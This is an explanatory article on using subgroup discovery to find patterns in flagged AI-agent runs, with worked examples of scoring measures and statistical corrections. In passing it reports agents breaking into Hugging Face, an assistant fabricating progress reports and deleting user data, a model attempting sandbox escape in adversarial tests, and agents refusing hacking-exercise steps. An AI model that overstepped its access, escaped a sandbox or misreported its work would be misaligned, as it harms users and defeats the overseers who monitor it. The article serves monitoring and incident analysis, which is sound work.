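# Subgroup discovery for finding incident patterns in AI-assisted monitoring: what it can and cannot explain

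## Monitoring logs, detectors and the search for unusual subgroups

Subgroup discovery is a data mining technique that searches a table of records for simple descriptions of groups in which some outcome is unusually common or rare. Given a hospital's patient files, it might return "over 70 AND taking two blood thinners", because patients who fit that description suffer bleeding far more often than patients in general. The technique dates from the 1990s, and its main uses have included medicine and engineering. Engineers who run large computer systems have since applied it to their records of slowdowns and failures, and people who monitor AI agents now face a similar problem.

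An agent is an AI system that works through a task on its own, calling tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter in a loop until it finishes or gives up. Each run leaves a long trail of text, and nobody can read all of it, so a detector screens it first. A *record* is one row of the data, such as one agent run or one incident report. A *detector* is a learned model, either a trained classifier or a language model acting as judge, that scores or flags records. A *flag* is the detector's classification of a record as an incident, and an *incident* is an event that really is the harm or failure the monitoring is meant to catch. Flags can be wrong, so the two terms are not interchangeable.

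Monitoring systems often run several detectors in sequence. In March 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) described a language model that read each coding session after it ended, including the agent's tool use and internal reasoning, and sent suspicious cases to people. By October, the system described in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) had more layers. Activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity) came first, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

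The people at the end of that chain have a lot to review. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two months later, Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) reported in the Reuters story *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* that the company was still searching its internal logs for other cases. One person briefed on the matter put the count at roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September. The number was still rising, and OpenAI expected the review to take months. A day after the Reuters story, Mills (2026) gave a far larger figure in the Axios story *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, which covered OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers together.

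The figures of two dozen and tens of thousands differ because the sources counted different things. Mills's sources counted any episode in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Some of the episodes came from red-teaming, tests in which a company tries to make its own model misbehave, and most of the episodes had caused no known harm in the real world. Mills also reports that the companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs, or more, so even a small percentage of bad behaviour produces too many cases for any team to read individually. Investigators therefore need to know what the cases have in common.

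### From transcripts to a table

A computer can search for common features only once the verdicts are in a table with other facts about each run. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) explain how to build one. They come from the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI, the evaluation group METR and several other organisations. They acknowledge that much of their advice rests on informal experiments and anecdote. By "log" they mean any record generated by the use of an AI system, including the user's instructions, the model's reasoning, tool outputs, timestamps and error codes. A "scanner" is any automated check that looks for a pattern in logs. Some scanners are plain keyword searches, and the ones built on a language model are detectors.

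Their worked example began with a disappointing result. Agents had attempted a set of hacking exercises and had done worse than expected. When the researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found agents that declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway through. Their first scanner looked for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". It caught a few cases, but models refuse in many different phrasings, and some clear refusals contained none of the keywords. So the researchers wrote grading instructions for a language model, which read each whole transcript and put it in one of four categories:

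- no refusal;
- partial refusal, where the agent balks but then makes real progress;
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without admitting as much;
- critical refusal, where it never attempts the task.

They then compared the verdicts with a researcher's own labels on 400 samples. The F1 score for detecting whether the agent had refused was 0.998. F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. Dubois and colleagues point out that refusal is fairly objective. Readers shouldn't expect the same score for subtler behaviour.

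While reviewing these results, the team noticed that some agents dropped the task and claimed it had no solution, which the scanner's instructions did not cover. The researchers widened the definition of indirect refusal to include such cases and ran the scanner again on the same transcripts. The verdicts could differ between the two runs because the definition had changed, so any pattern later found in the verdicts depends partly on the definition used.

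After the scan, each transcript is a row in a table. According to Dubois and colleagues, the columns typically hold the scanner's scores, its explanations with references to particular messages, the original metadata (model, task, success or failure, timestamps), and features of the transcript such as its length, the tools used and any errors. In subgroup discovery, one column is the *target*, the outcome whose unusual distribution the analyst is looking for. The target may be the scanner's flag or, where people have checked the cases, the confirmed incident. The search builds its subgroup descriptions from conditions on the metadata and transcript features. It can't use the free-text explanations unless someone first turns them into attributes.

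Two decisions about how to prepare the logs limit what the search can find. The first is how much each record covers. A record can be a single message, a stretch of a transcript or a whole run, and the choice affects how common a behaviour looks. If an agent tries one forbidden command in a run of 300 messages, counting by message gives one bad record in 300, while counting by run gives one out of one. The second decision is which facts to keep. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools as material that can help explain an incident, and recommends what developers should retain for investigators. This information matters for pattern search for the same reason. If a faulty version of a tool causes the trouble but nobody logged tool versions, the search can only return whatever correlates with that version,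 perhaps a range of dates or the name of one team.

### What the flags have in common

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI system in which reasoning models searched ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, then judged whether the assistant had caused it. Conversations with such a decline were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The reasoning models recorded what had gone wrong across millions of conversations and clustered these diagnoses into common themes. In one conversation, the assistant had promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and then invented progress reports. In another, it had responded to an ambiguous request with spreadsheet code that deleted whole rows of the user's data.

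Clustering flagged records shows what kinds of trouble occur, but the analyst also needs the records without flags to see where trouble concentrates. Finding that 70% of flagged runs are coding tasks means very little if 70% of all the company's runs are coding tasks. Sheahan's comparison of models comes closer to showing where trouble concentrates. The judges found that problems with GPT-5 were more likely to concern conversational tone than problems with its predecessor GPT-4o. Here the condition "the model is GPT-5" selects a subgroup of the records, and the analyst compares the outcome in that subgroup with the outcome elsewhere.

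Subgroup discovery automates many comparisons of this sort. A *description* is a rule, usually several conditions joined by AND, and a *subgroup* is the set of all records that satisfy it. The analyst chooses the target and the attributes. An algorithm then tries combinations of conditions and scores each one, usually by weighing the subgroup's size against its deviation from the whole. It returns a short list of the highest-scoring descriptions. These are short enough to read, and an engineer who knows the system can often tell quickly whether one makes sense.

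In *Subgroup Discovery* (2015), a review of the field, Atzmueller stresses that subgroups are local patterns, in contrast to global models. A global model, such as a classifier, has to give an answer for every record, whereas a subgroup covers only some of the records, so a good list of subgroups may leave out most of the incidents. Any figure for a subgroup also has to be reported with the subgroup's description. For example, Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, in 1.5% of test runs. Mills notes that these were adversarial experiments in which the task had no solution inside the sandbox, so the figure applies to runs that meet those conditions and should not be quoted as the model's general rate of escape attempts.

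### In place of an opaque model, or on top of one

Incident teams use subgroup discovery in two ways, and what the results describe depends on which one they use. Remil (2021), in *How Can Subgroup Discovery Help AIOps?*, tried both at Infologic, a French software company. (AIOps is the use of machine learning to run and repair computer systems.) Remil started from the premise that engineers are slow to adopt the best-performing models in this area because they can't see how the models reach a decision.

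One option is to mine the records directly, without the opaque model. Remil and colleagues took more than 140,000 database queries from the company's production servers and broke each into attributes, such as the tables and fields it used. They added performance measurements, facts about the environment and any alerts. An analyst could then search for groups of queries with unusually long running times. The search found properties associated with poor performance, and these pointed to known kinds of fault such as missing indexes (lookup structures that spare a database from reading a whole table). A server's clock measures running time, so the definition of "slow" did not depend on a learned model.

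The other answer is to keep the opaque model and add readable explanations of its decisions. Remil's group trained a model to send each new incident report to the right maintenance team, using about 170,000 reports filed by Infologic's users. Existing tools could explain any single decision, but reading a separate explanation for every report was impractical, so the group sorted the reports into a limited number of subgroups. Each subgroup had a description and one simple explanation that imitated the model's decisions for all the reports in it. Remil reports that these explanations imitated the model closely.

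A subgroup of slow queries describes the database, whereas a subgroup from the triage study describes the triage model. If that model regularly sends printing problems to the wrong team, a faithful summary will describe that mistake as clearly as the model's correct decisions. Similarly, a subgroup found in agent logs describes where agents cause harm if the target is confirmed incidents, but where the detector flags activity if the target is flags. Drawing conclusions about the agents' behaviour from those flags requires a separate argument.

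Mining the records directly does not replace everything that an opaque model does. A detector gives a result for each new run as it comes in, but a list of subgroups gives no result for a run that matches none of its descriptions. The list can therefore replace a detector much more easily for explaining past incidents than for raising alerts.

### Candidates to test

Atzmueller lists "automatic hypotheses generation" among the purposes of subgroup discovery, and Remil likewise writes of extracting hypotheses from data. The word "hypotheses" should be taken literally. The algorithm compares a great many descriptions and returns those that look unusual in one particular table. Such a description deserves a closer look, but it becomes a finding only after it passes a test it could have failed, such as a check on runs left out of the search or a review by people who read the transcripts without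 knowing the verdict. Dubois and colleagues make the same distinction for log analysis in general, writing that exploration alone is not rigorous evidence and that systematic statistical analysis has to follow it. They do allow that a team can sometimes act on a scanner's hits without formal statistics, for instance when a scanner in live use flags behaviour that needs an immediate response, or when a refusal during an evaluation prompts further attempts to get the model to do the task.

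Suppose a company has records of 10,000 agent runs. Its detector has flagged 400 of them, or 4%, and nobody has yet checked which flags are right. A search of the records returns two subgroups. Subgroup S contains deployment tasks (putting new software into service) that ran for longer than two hours, and subgroup B contains runs that called one particular external tool.

| Group | Runs | Flags | Flag rate | Flags expected at the overall 4% |
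|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10,000 | 400 | 4% | 400 |
| S: deployment task AND longer than two hours | 500 | 60 | 12% | 20 |
| B: calls one external tool | 50 | 15 | 30% | 2 |

B has the higher rate, but it rests on only 15 flags. If the detector had not flagged five of those runs, the rate would have been 20%. Five fewer flags in S would lower its rate only from 12% to 11%. S also accounts for many more of the flags than B, with 15% of the total from 5% of the runs, so an incident team with limited time would probably start with S.

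In this log, flags are three times as common among the long deployment runs in S as among runs in general, but the difference could have several explanations. Agents may misbehave more when a deployment takes a long time, in which case the company should tighten their permissions. The extra flags could also be false alarms, because a two-hour transcript contains more text that a detector might wrongly flag, and then the company should repair the detector. The high rate in S may be due to chance, since a search through thousands of descriptions will turn up some high rates by luck, and then the company should change nothing. Or most of the long deployments may have run on one version of the agent that would cause the same trouble on any task, in which case the company should withdraw that version.

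## How a subgroup is defined, scored and found

To choose between these explanations, it helps to know how the analyst found S. The analyst picked a language for writing descriptions, a formula for scoring them and an algorithm for searching through them. Other choices would have put B at the top of the list, or left both groups off it.

### The description language

Each condition in a description concerns one attribute, such as "task = deployment" or "run time above two hours". The subgroup's *support* is the number of records that meet all the conditions. S has a support of 500 runs, or 5% of the log. Adding a condition gives a *refinement*, which covers the same records or fewer. Atzmueller notes that the description with no conditions covers the whole table.

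The language also determines which conditions a description may contain. *What makes my queries slow?* (Remil, Bendimerad and colleagues, 2021) defines the language used for Infologic's database logs. A condition on a number can use any interval, a condition on a category must name a single value, and a condition on a yes/no attribute must say yes or no. The paper's toy example has 11 queries, five of which (45%) took longer than ten seconds and so count as slow. Four of the 11 filter on one particular date field and all four are slow, so an engineer who sees that description may well suspect that the field lacks an index.

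The same table shows how much the result depends on the definition of the target. Three queries read a certain database table while the server was raising a critical alert about the number of active sessions. They averaged 14.22 seconds, against 9.12 for all queries, so the subgroup seems to stand out clearly when the target is duration. It stands out much less when the target is a yes/no label for "slow", because one of the three finished in 8.95 seconds and doesn't count as slow. The same problem arises with a detector that scores each agent run, because converting scores to flags removes the difference between a near miss and a harmless run.

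The analyst also has to keep the target, and any column that restates it, out of the descriptions. Otherwise the best description of the flagged runs will be "detector score above 0.9", which only restates that they were flagged.

The task took this general form in the 1990s. *Subgroup Discovery with CN2-SD* (Lavrač, Kavšek and colleagues, 2004) traces it to Klösgen's EXPLORA system (1996) and Wrobel's MIDOS (1997). Wrobel's *An Algorithm for Multi-relational Discovery of Subgroups* gives a definition that is still useful. The analyst supplies a database, a description language, a scoring formula and a number k, and the algorithm returns up to k descriptions, none of which scores lower than any description left out. Wrobel's example was a group of patients who had once been treated in a small hospital and had more complications than patients in general. MIDOS could find such a group even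 when patients and treatments were in separate tables, much as an agent log may keep runs in one table and tool calls in another.

### Rules, clusters and trees

A classification rule has the same form as a subgroup description, but it is meant to predict. As a prediction, "deployment task AND longer than two hours, therefore flagged" is wrong for 440 of the 500 runs it covers. A learner that maximises accuracy would reject it, because the rule "never flagged" is right for 96% of the runs in this log. S is interesting as a subgroup because 12% of its runs are flagged, three times the overall rate. Lavrač and colleagues note that subgroup discovery can tolerate many more false positives than classification can.

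CN2-SD adapts a classification learner called CN2 to find subgroups, mostly by changing how it scores rules and what it does with records that a rule already covers. Todorovski, Flach and Lavrač had earlier tried the new score in CN2 as a replacement for accuracy. On 23 standard datasets, CN2-SD produced far fewer rules than CN2, and each rule covered more records.

Association rule mining searches for attributes that tend to occur together, with no outcome fixed in advance. The closely related frequent itemset mining looks for combinations of attributes that are common in the data, regardless of outcome. *Conformalized Exceptional Model Mining* (2025) gives the example of smokers aged 30 or over. Clustering also has no target. It groups similar records, and someone then has to work out what the members of a cluster share.

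A decision tree has a target, and each of its branches reads like a description. But a tree divides the table into parts that do not overlap, and every branch begins with the same first split. If a tree first splits the agent runs by type of task, it scatters B's 50 runs over several branches and can no longer have one leaf for "calls the external tool". Subgroups can overlap, so a search can return both S and B even if some runs belong to both.

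### Size against deviation

For a yes/no target, most quality measures multiply a size term by a difference in rates:

quality = n^a × (p − p₀)

Here n is the number of records in the subgroup, p is its target rate, p₀ is the overall rate, and a is a number from 0 to 1 that the analyst chooses. With a = 1, and with the size given as a share of all N records, the result is *weighted relative accuracy*, or WRAcc:

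WRAcc = (n / N) × (p − p₀)

The score is 0.05 × (0.12 − 0.04) = 0.004 for S and 0.005 × (0.30 − 0.04) = 0.0013 for B. Multiplying these scores by the 10,000 runs gives 40 and 13, the number of flags in each subgroup beyond the 20 and 2 expected at the overall rate.

So S wins by WRAcc, but the result changes as soon as size counts for less.

| Measure | S | B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRAcc (a = 1) | 0.004 | 0.0013 | S |
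| Square root of size (a = 0.5) | 1.79 | 1.84 | B |
| Difference in rates (a = 0) | 0.08 | 0.26 | B |
| Lift (p / p₀) | 3 | 7.5 | B |

*Lift* is the ratio of the two rates. It always ranks subgroups in the same order as a = 0, since p₀ is the same for all of them. S and B swap ranks when a is just above 0.51. At a = 0.5, B narrowly outscores S, but with 14 flags instead of 15 it would score 1.70 and rank below S.

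Every row uses the same log, so the pattern the incident team sees first depends only on the measure. No measure is correct in general, but the purpose of the search can guide the choice. A team that wants to account for as many of the 400 flags as possible has good reason to use WRAcc, which counts excess flags. For a team looking for a specific malfunction, a small group with a very high rate may be the better lead. Lift then makes sense, provided the team also sets a minimum support. Without one, a single flagged run with an unusual combination of attributes could rank first, because its lift would be 25, the highest possible in this log.

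WRAcc has the opposite weakness, because its score rises whenever a broader description adds records whose rate is even slightly above average. Suppose the log also holds 1,500 shorter deployments, and the detector flagged 5% of them. Dropping "longer than two hours" from S would then give a group of 2,000 runs with 135 flags. Its WRAcc is 0.0055, above the 0.004 for S, although its flag rate is only 6.75%. The list would now begin with "deployment task", and the more informative description of long deployments would rank lower.

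Comparing scores across papers requires checking the formula, because papers use the name "WRAcc" for different ones. Lavrač and colleagues reserve it for the version with a = 1 and present the square root, which reduces the influence of size, as one of Klösgen's alternatives. Some other papers take the square root of the size term and still call the result WRAcc. In the agent log, that change would be enough to rank B first.

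The formula above compares a subgroup with all records, including its own. Another option is to compare it only with the records outside it, but *EsmamDS* (2021) warns that this changes the task and may change the results. The gap changes little for a small subgroup like S. The flag rate outside S is 3.6%, so the gap grows from 8 percentage points to 8.4. For a subgroup that covers half the table, the gap doubles.

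The target can span several columns. *Exceptional model mining* fits a small statistical model to them and looks for subgroups in which the fitted model differs from the one for the whole table. In the example from *Redescription Model Mining* (2021), the model is the correlation between students' exam preparation time and their final score. A subgroup is interesting if that correlation is much stronger or weaker than it is among students in general. *SubROC* (2025) applies the method to columns that hold a classifier's outputs and the right answers, searching for subgroups in which the classifier is unusually good or bad at ranking positive cases above negative ones. An incident team could look for its detector's blind spots in the same way, if people have checked enough runs to supply the right answers.

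### Searching without trying everything

A table with 100 possible conditions allows 166,750 descriptions of up to three conditions, which a computer can score quickly. With no limit on length, there are 2^100 combinations, about a million trillion trillion. Many are contradictory, but far too many remain to try one by one.

The usual shortcut is *beam search*, which Proença, Grünwald and colleagues describe in *Robust subgroup discovery* (2022). The algorithm scores every description with one condition and keeps the best few, for example ten. It then extends each of the ten with every other condition, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this until the descriptions reach a maximum length. With 100 conditions and a limit of three, that takes about 2,000 evaluations, compared with 166,750 for a complete search. The 2021 preprint of the same paper cites experiments by Meeng and Knobbe in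 which beam search was competitive with a complete search in quality and considerably faster.

Beam search can still miss a good subgroup, because two conditions that are uninteresting alone can be interesting together. For example, the detector might have flagged 4% of all deployment tasks, because short deployments had unusually few flags, and 4% of all long runs, for a similar reason. Neither condition would then score above zero alone, so the algorithm would not keep either among its ten and would never reach S. *Monte Carlo tree search* reduces this risk by dividing its effort between promising descriptions and barely explored parts of the search space. *Anytime Discovery of a Diverse Set of Patterns* (2016) applies it to subgroup discovery.

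An exhaustive search can rule out such misses without scoring every description. To do this, it uses an *optimistic estimate*, an upper bound on the score of any refinement of a given description. If that bound is lower than the worst score on the current list of results, the algorithm can skip all of that description's refinements.

For WRAcc the estimate takes a few lines to derive. Suppose a refinement of S keeps t of its flagged runs and u of its unflagged ones. Then its score is

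((t + u) / N) × (t / (t + u) − p₀) = (t × (1 − p₀) − u × p₀) / N

With p₀ = 0.04, each flagged run adds 0.96 to the sum in the brackets on the right and each unflagged run subtracts 0.04. (For S itself, 60 × 0.96 − 440 × 0.04 = 40, as before.) A refinement can only remove runs from S, however many conditions the analyst adds, so the highest possible score comes from keeping all 60 flagged runs and removing all 440 unflagged ones, which gives (60 / 10,000) × 0.96 = 0.00576. Since S scores only 0.004, a refinement could score higher, and the search has to continue through the refinements of S.

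For B, the same calculation gives (15 / 10,000) × 0.96 = 0.00144, so if the analyst wants only the single best subgroup and the algorithm has already found S, the algorithm can discard all refinements of B without evaluating them.

Wrobel originally assumed that a refinement might keep all of a subgroup's records and still reach a target rate of 100%. This gives looser estimates of 0.048 for S and 0.0048 for B. Because B's estimate is above 0.004, the algorithm would have had to search B's refinements. Grosskreutz, Rüping and Wrobel published the sharper estimate in *Tight Optimistic Estimates for Fast Subgroup Discovery* (2008) and proved that it is *tight*, meaning that some subset of the subgroup's records always reaches it. They also derived tight estimates for targets with more than two values. In their experiments, the new estimates made the search up to ten times faster.

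A tight estimate equals the score of some subset of the records, but there may be no description that selects that subset. The 60 flagged runs in S would score 0.00576 as a group, but perhaps no combination of logged attributes picks out exactly those 60. As *Identifying Consistent Statements about Numerical Data with Dispersion-Corrected Subgroup Discovery* (2017) explains, an estimate that considered only describable subsets would be sharper. Computing one generally means solving the search problem, so algorithms use the estimate that ignores whether a description exists.

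### What an optimal score leaves open

When an exhaustive search finishes, its top result is optimal only in the sense that no other description in the same language scores higher on the same records by the same measure. Beam search can't guarantee this.

If run times range from 1 to 300 minutes, that attribute alone has 45,150 possible intervals, so analysts often divide numbers into a few bins before the search. With bins cut at one hour and three hours, the search cannot express S, which has a cut at two hours. It will return the best description the bins allow, perhaps "deployment task AND longer than one hour", and correctly report it as optimal. Atzmueller warns that cutting numbers into ranges loses information and can make results hard to interpret, particularly in the analysis of technical faults. Some beam searches choose new cut points at every step, which helps, but they do not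 guarantee finding the best description.

The guarantee also doesn't cover attributes missing from the table, such as an unlogged agent version, so S could be the optimal description and still lead the team to the wrong repair.

Another problem is that a list of the ten best descriptions can easily contain ten versions of one finding. If "deployment task AND longer than 120 minutes" scores well, so will the same description with 118 or 125 minutes, or with an extra condition that nearly all of those runs meet. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) reports an example from medical data, using the popular Python package PySubgroup. The top result was patients under 74 with neither coronary artery disease nor cerebrovascular disease, and the third was patients under 72 with neither coronary artery disease nor hepatitis.

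Simple filters can remove some redundant subgroups. Atzmueller describes a *relevance* test that drops a subgroup if another contains all of its flagged records and no unflagged records that the first lacks. A stricter filter drops any refinement whose target rate is lower than that of a shorter description it extends. Neither filter catches two subgroups that overlap by 95% when each has a few flagged records that the other lacks. Two different descriptions can also cover the same records, which *Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions* (2024) treats as useful.

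CN2-SD deals with overlap by giving the flagged records in each subgroup it finds less weight in the next round of the search. In one version, these records count half after one subgroup has covered them, a third after two, and so on. In the agent log, this halves the weight of S's 60 flagged runs after the first round. If no run belongs to both groups, S's score falls from 0.004 to 0.00126 in the second round and B's is 0.00132, so B now ranks above S. Every near-copy of S also scores lower.

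### Lists that pay for their length

Proença and colleagues score the whole list of results together. In a *subgroup list*, order matters because each record belongs only to the first description it matches. Records that match none fall under a default entry with the overall rate.

They choose what goes on the list using the principle of *minimum description length*. Suppose you want to send the column of 10,000 verdicts to someone who already has the rest of the table. If you tell the recipient to expect 12% flags in a certain group, you can use a shorter code for that group's verdicts, but you also have to send the group's description. The best list makes the whole message shortest.

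For S, the verdicts can be encoded in fewer bits, and the reduction is n times the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The divergence between rates of 12% and 4% is 0.08 bits per run, so the reduction for the 500 runs in S is about 40 bits. The sender needs roughly 5 extra bits because the group's rate isn't known in advance. The description also takes bits, and it takes more as the number of conditions grows and as there are more attributes and values to choose from. In the paper's example on car prices, a list with one two-condition description drawn from 17 attributes takes about 16 bits. If describing S took a similar number, including it would shorten the message by about 19 bits, so S belongs on the list.

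Once S is on the list, the description "deployment task AND longer than 110 minutes" can cover only the deployments that took between 110 and 120 minutes. So few runs would hardly ever save enough bits to offset those needed to encode the description. B covers different behaviour and saves about 28 bits before its own description is counted, so it can still be added. Each description also takes more bits to encode when the search could have returned more descriptions, which gives some protection against chance findings.

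An entry lower down in a subgroup list means "this description, and none of the ones above it", so readers can't quote it alone. Finding the best possible list is also NP-hard, which in practice rules out an exact answer for most real tables. SSD++, the algorithm by Proença and colleagues, adds one subgroup at a time and finds each by beam search, so it does not guarantee the best list. Across 54 datasets, they report better quality, better performance on unseen data and better list sizes than earlier methods achieved.

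### Choosing the size first

All of these measures combine size and deviation into a single number. *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates them. The user sets a minimum support, and the method looks for the subgroup of at least that size that deviates most from the whole, measured by KL divergence.

Their main theorem assumes that the table divides into regions, called atoms, and that the target has the same distribution everywhere within an atom. Then, for any minimum support, there is a best subgroup that consists of whole atoms plus part of at most one more. The proof starts from a subgroup that contains parts of two atoms and trades records of one for records of the other, keeping the total size fixed. KL divergence is a convex function of the number of records traded, so it is highest at one end of the range, where one of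 the atoms is either completely in or completely out of the subgroup. Repeating this step leaves at most one partial atom.

The best subgroup may therefore join several regions with OR, but most search methods allow only AND. Suppose that S and B are both atoms with no runs in common. Together they contain 550 runs and 75 flags, a rate of 13.6%. The combined group is larger and more unusual than S, but it may be impossible to describe with a single chain of ANDs. If the user asks for at least 300 runs, the best choice under the theorem is all of B plus any 250 runs from S, with an expected rate of 15%. A search limited to single conjunctions would have to return a worse group, such as S, which has a rate of 12%.

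The theorem identifies the group that deviates most, which is what someone needs when choosing a fixed number of runs to review. For explaining the flags, S and B are more useful as separate entries. The combined group, "calls the external tool OR is a long deployment", may well join two unrelated faults that an engineer would have to separate again before repairing anything.

Real data only approximates the theorem's atoms, so Yang and colleagues wrote a program that learns approximate atoms with a kind of decision tree and then selects among them greedily. They compared it with four other methods on 19 datasets with numeric targets, at five support thresholds, and it had the best result in 78 of the 95 comparisons. Part of that margin comes from the test setup. The other methods ran on their default settings, most of them optimize scores that also depend on subgroup size, and they received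 a zero whenever they returned no subgroup above the threshold. At the lowest threshold, 50 records, the other methods received fewer of these zeros, and the new program was still best on 14 of the 19 datasets.

Yang and colleagues also ran a simulation that is relevant to every small subgroup. They compared a real subgroup, covering 8% of the population with a KL divergence of about 0.25, with a spurious one, covering 15% with no divergence. They drew samples from both 300 times and scored each subgroup by multiplying its support by its estimated divergence. With 30 records from the real subgroup and proportionally more from the spurious one, the spurious subgroup scored higher more than 20% of the time.

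This happens easily because the spurious group has almost twice the support of the real subgroup. The real subgroup's true score is 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02, which the spurious group can match with an estimated divergence of about 0.13, and estimates from a few dozen records are often that far off. Weighting by support multiplies the error in the larger group here, although it is meant to protect against unreliable small groups.

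The 20% figure does not apply directly to a search for flags by WRAcc. The simulation used a numeric target, which requires estimating the whole shape of the distribution, and the resulting estimates of KL divergence tend to be too high when the true value is zero. The difference between two flag rates does not have this bias for a group chosen in advance. But S and B were selected for scoring highest among thousands of candidates, so their scores are likely to be too high whichever measure is used.

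## When a subgroup is more than a chance finding

Searching through thousands of candidates inflates the scores of S and B, and it can also return groups whose runs have no real tendency to be flagged.

### How luck produces patterns

Suppose the agent log records forty yes/no properties of each run, such as whether the agent opened a browser, and the analyst allows descriptions of up to three properties. That gives 40 single properties, 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, or 10,700 candidates. If the flags are unrelated to any of these properties, a group of 25 runs will contain one flag on average, and the probability of five or more is about 0.0028. Five flags would look suspicious in a single group the analyst had chosen in advance. But if all 10,700 candidates cover 25 runs each, about 30 of them will have five or more flags by chance.

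Those 30 groups would have flag rates of at least 20%, compared with 12% for S. Real candidates vary in size, and many share most of their runs. The overlap does not change the average of 30, but it makes the lucky groups cluster together. An analyst who sees six similar descriptions near the top of the list may mistake them for six separate pieces of evidence.

*A tutorial on statistically sound pattern discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2018) defines a false discovery as a pattern that appears in the sample but does not hold in the wider population. A company that has logged every run it ever made doesn't have a sample in the ordinary sense, but it still wants to know about the process behind the log, because the same process will produce next month's runs.

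*Discovering significant rules* (Webb, 2006) shows how many false rules a search can return when it doesn't correct for the number of rules it tests. The experiment used 100 tables of random data, each with 10,000 records and 100 unrelated yes/no attributes. A program searched each table for up to 1,000 rules of the form "records with these attributes tend to have that one". Each rule had to pass an ordinary significance test with a *p-value* of at most 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real connection. The program found the full 1,000 rules in every table, and all of them were false.

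### Counting every candidate

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*. The analyst divides the acceptable risk of error, usually 0.05, by the number of candidates, and accepts only p-values at or below the result. With 10,700 candidates, the threshold is 0.0000047, and a group of 25 runs needs eight flags instead of five to pass. Webb's random tables had 2.8 million possible rules, so the threshold was about 0.00000002, and no rule in any of the 100 tables passed.

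The correction guarantees that the probability of one or more false discoveries, the *family-wise error rate*, is at most 0.05. This holds however much the candidates overlap, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. The guarantee requires valid p-values and a count of every candidate the search could have returned.

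Analysts can easily correct for the wrong number of tests. In one random table, Webb kept only the 12 rules with the most matching records and corrected for 12 tests. Two passed, although both were false, because the filter had favoured rules that chance had inflated. For the same reason, an incident team can't correct for just the ten descriptions on its list if an algorithm chose them from 10,700. It can, however, leave out groups that are too small ever to pass. A group of three runs, all flagged, has a p-value of about 0.00006, which is above the threshold, so the team can drop groups of three or fewer from the count without looking at their flags.

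S and B both pass easily. If S were a random selection of runs, the probability of 60 or more flags would be less than one in ten trillion. For B, the probability of 15 or more would be less than one in a billion. But the correction becomes stricter as the description language grows. With 100 conditions and up to six in a description, there are about 1.27 billion candidates, and the threshold falls to about one in 25 billion. S still passes, but B no longer does, even though its runs and flags are the same.

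A team that can tolerate a few false leads may prefer the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of false discoveries among the patterns reported. It sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one no greater than q × r / m, where r is its rank and q is the chosen limit. It then accepts every candidate up to that rank. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to be dependent only in certain positive ways.

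### Testing on runs the search has not seen

Webb also proposed *holdout evaluation*, which avoids counting the whole search space. The analyst splits the records at random, searches one part for a short list of descriptions, and uses the other part, the holdout, only to test that list. Because the flags in the holdout did not influence which descriptions made the list, the analyst needs to correct only for the length of the list. For ten descriptions, the threshold is 0.005.

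If the agent log is split in half and the rates stay the same, B will have about 25 runs in the holdout, with seven or eight flags. The probability of seven or more flags by chance is about 0.00004, so B passes even if the search went through a billion descriptions. This again keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 0.05, provided the holdout is independent of the searched data and the team uses it only once. If someone sees a description fail, changes two hours to three and tests again on the same holdout, the holdout has become part of the search.

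The holdout method leaves less data for both the search and the test. In another of Webb's experiments, each table contained 40 true rules of varying strength. The Bonferroni correction found all of them, while the holdout method missed the eight weakest because its search, run on half the data, did not find them. On real data, the holdout method usually found more rules, especially in large search spaces. One set of supermarket purchases allowed 1.66 × 10²³ possible rules, of which 51 passed the Bonferroni correction and 101 passed the holdout test.

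Webb also found that, across all the real datasets and settings, the holdout method missed 2,554 of the 16,238 results that passed the Bonferroni correction. In 2,021 of those cases, the rule never reached the test, usually because too few records matched it in the half of the data that the program searched. So a team that uses a holdout should lower its minimum group size to match the smaller table.

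### Shuffling the flags

Another approach is to run the whole search on data that contain no real patterns and see how well it appears to do. Duivesteijn (2013), in *Exceptional Model Mining*, describes a version developed with Knobbe. For the agent log it would work like this:

1. Leave the task, run time and tools of every run in place, and shuffle the 400 flags among the 10,000 runs.
2. Repeat the original search with the same settings, and note the best score.
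3. Do this many times with new shuffles.
4. Compare the score of S in the real log with the best scores from the shuffled logs.

Each shuffled log goes through the complete search, so the comparison accounts for the number of candidates, which nobody has to count, and for their overlap. The comparison assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that if the flags are unrelated to the properties, every arrangement of the flags over the runs is equally likely.

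In the last step, Duivesteijn fits a normal curve to the best chance scores and reads a p-value from it. Counting the chance scores that exceed the real one would give zero for every strong pattern, so strong patterns could not be ranked against each other. Duivesteijn justifies the normal curve with the central limit theorem, but that theorem concerns averages. These scores are maxima, which often have a longer upper tail than a normal curve, so very small p-values from this method may be too small.

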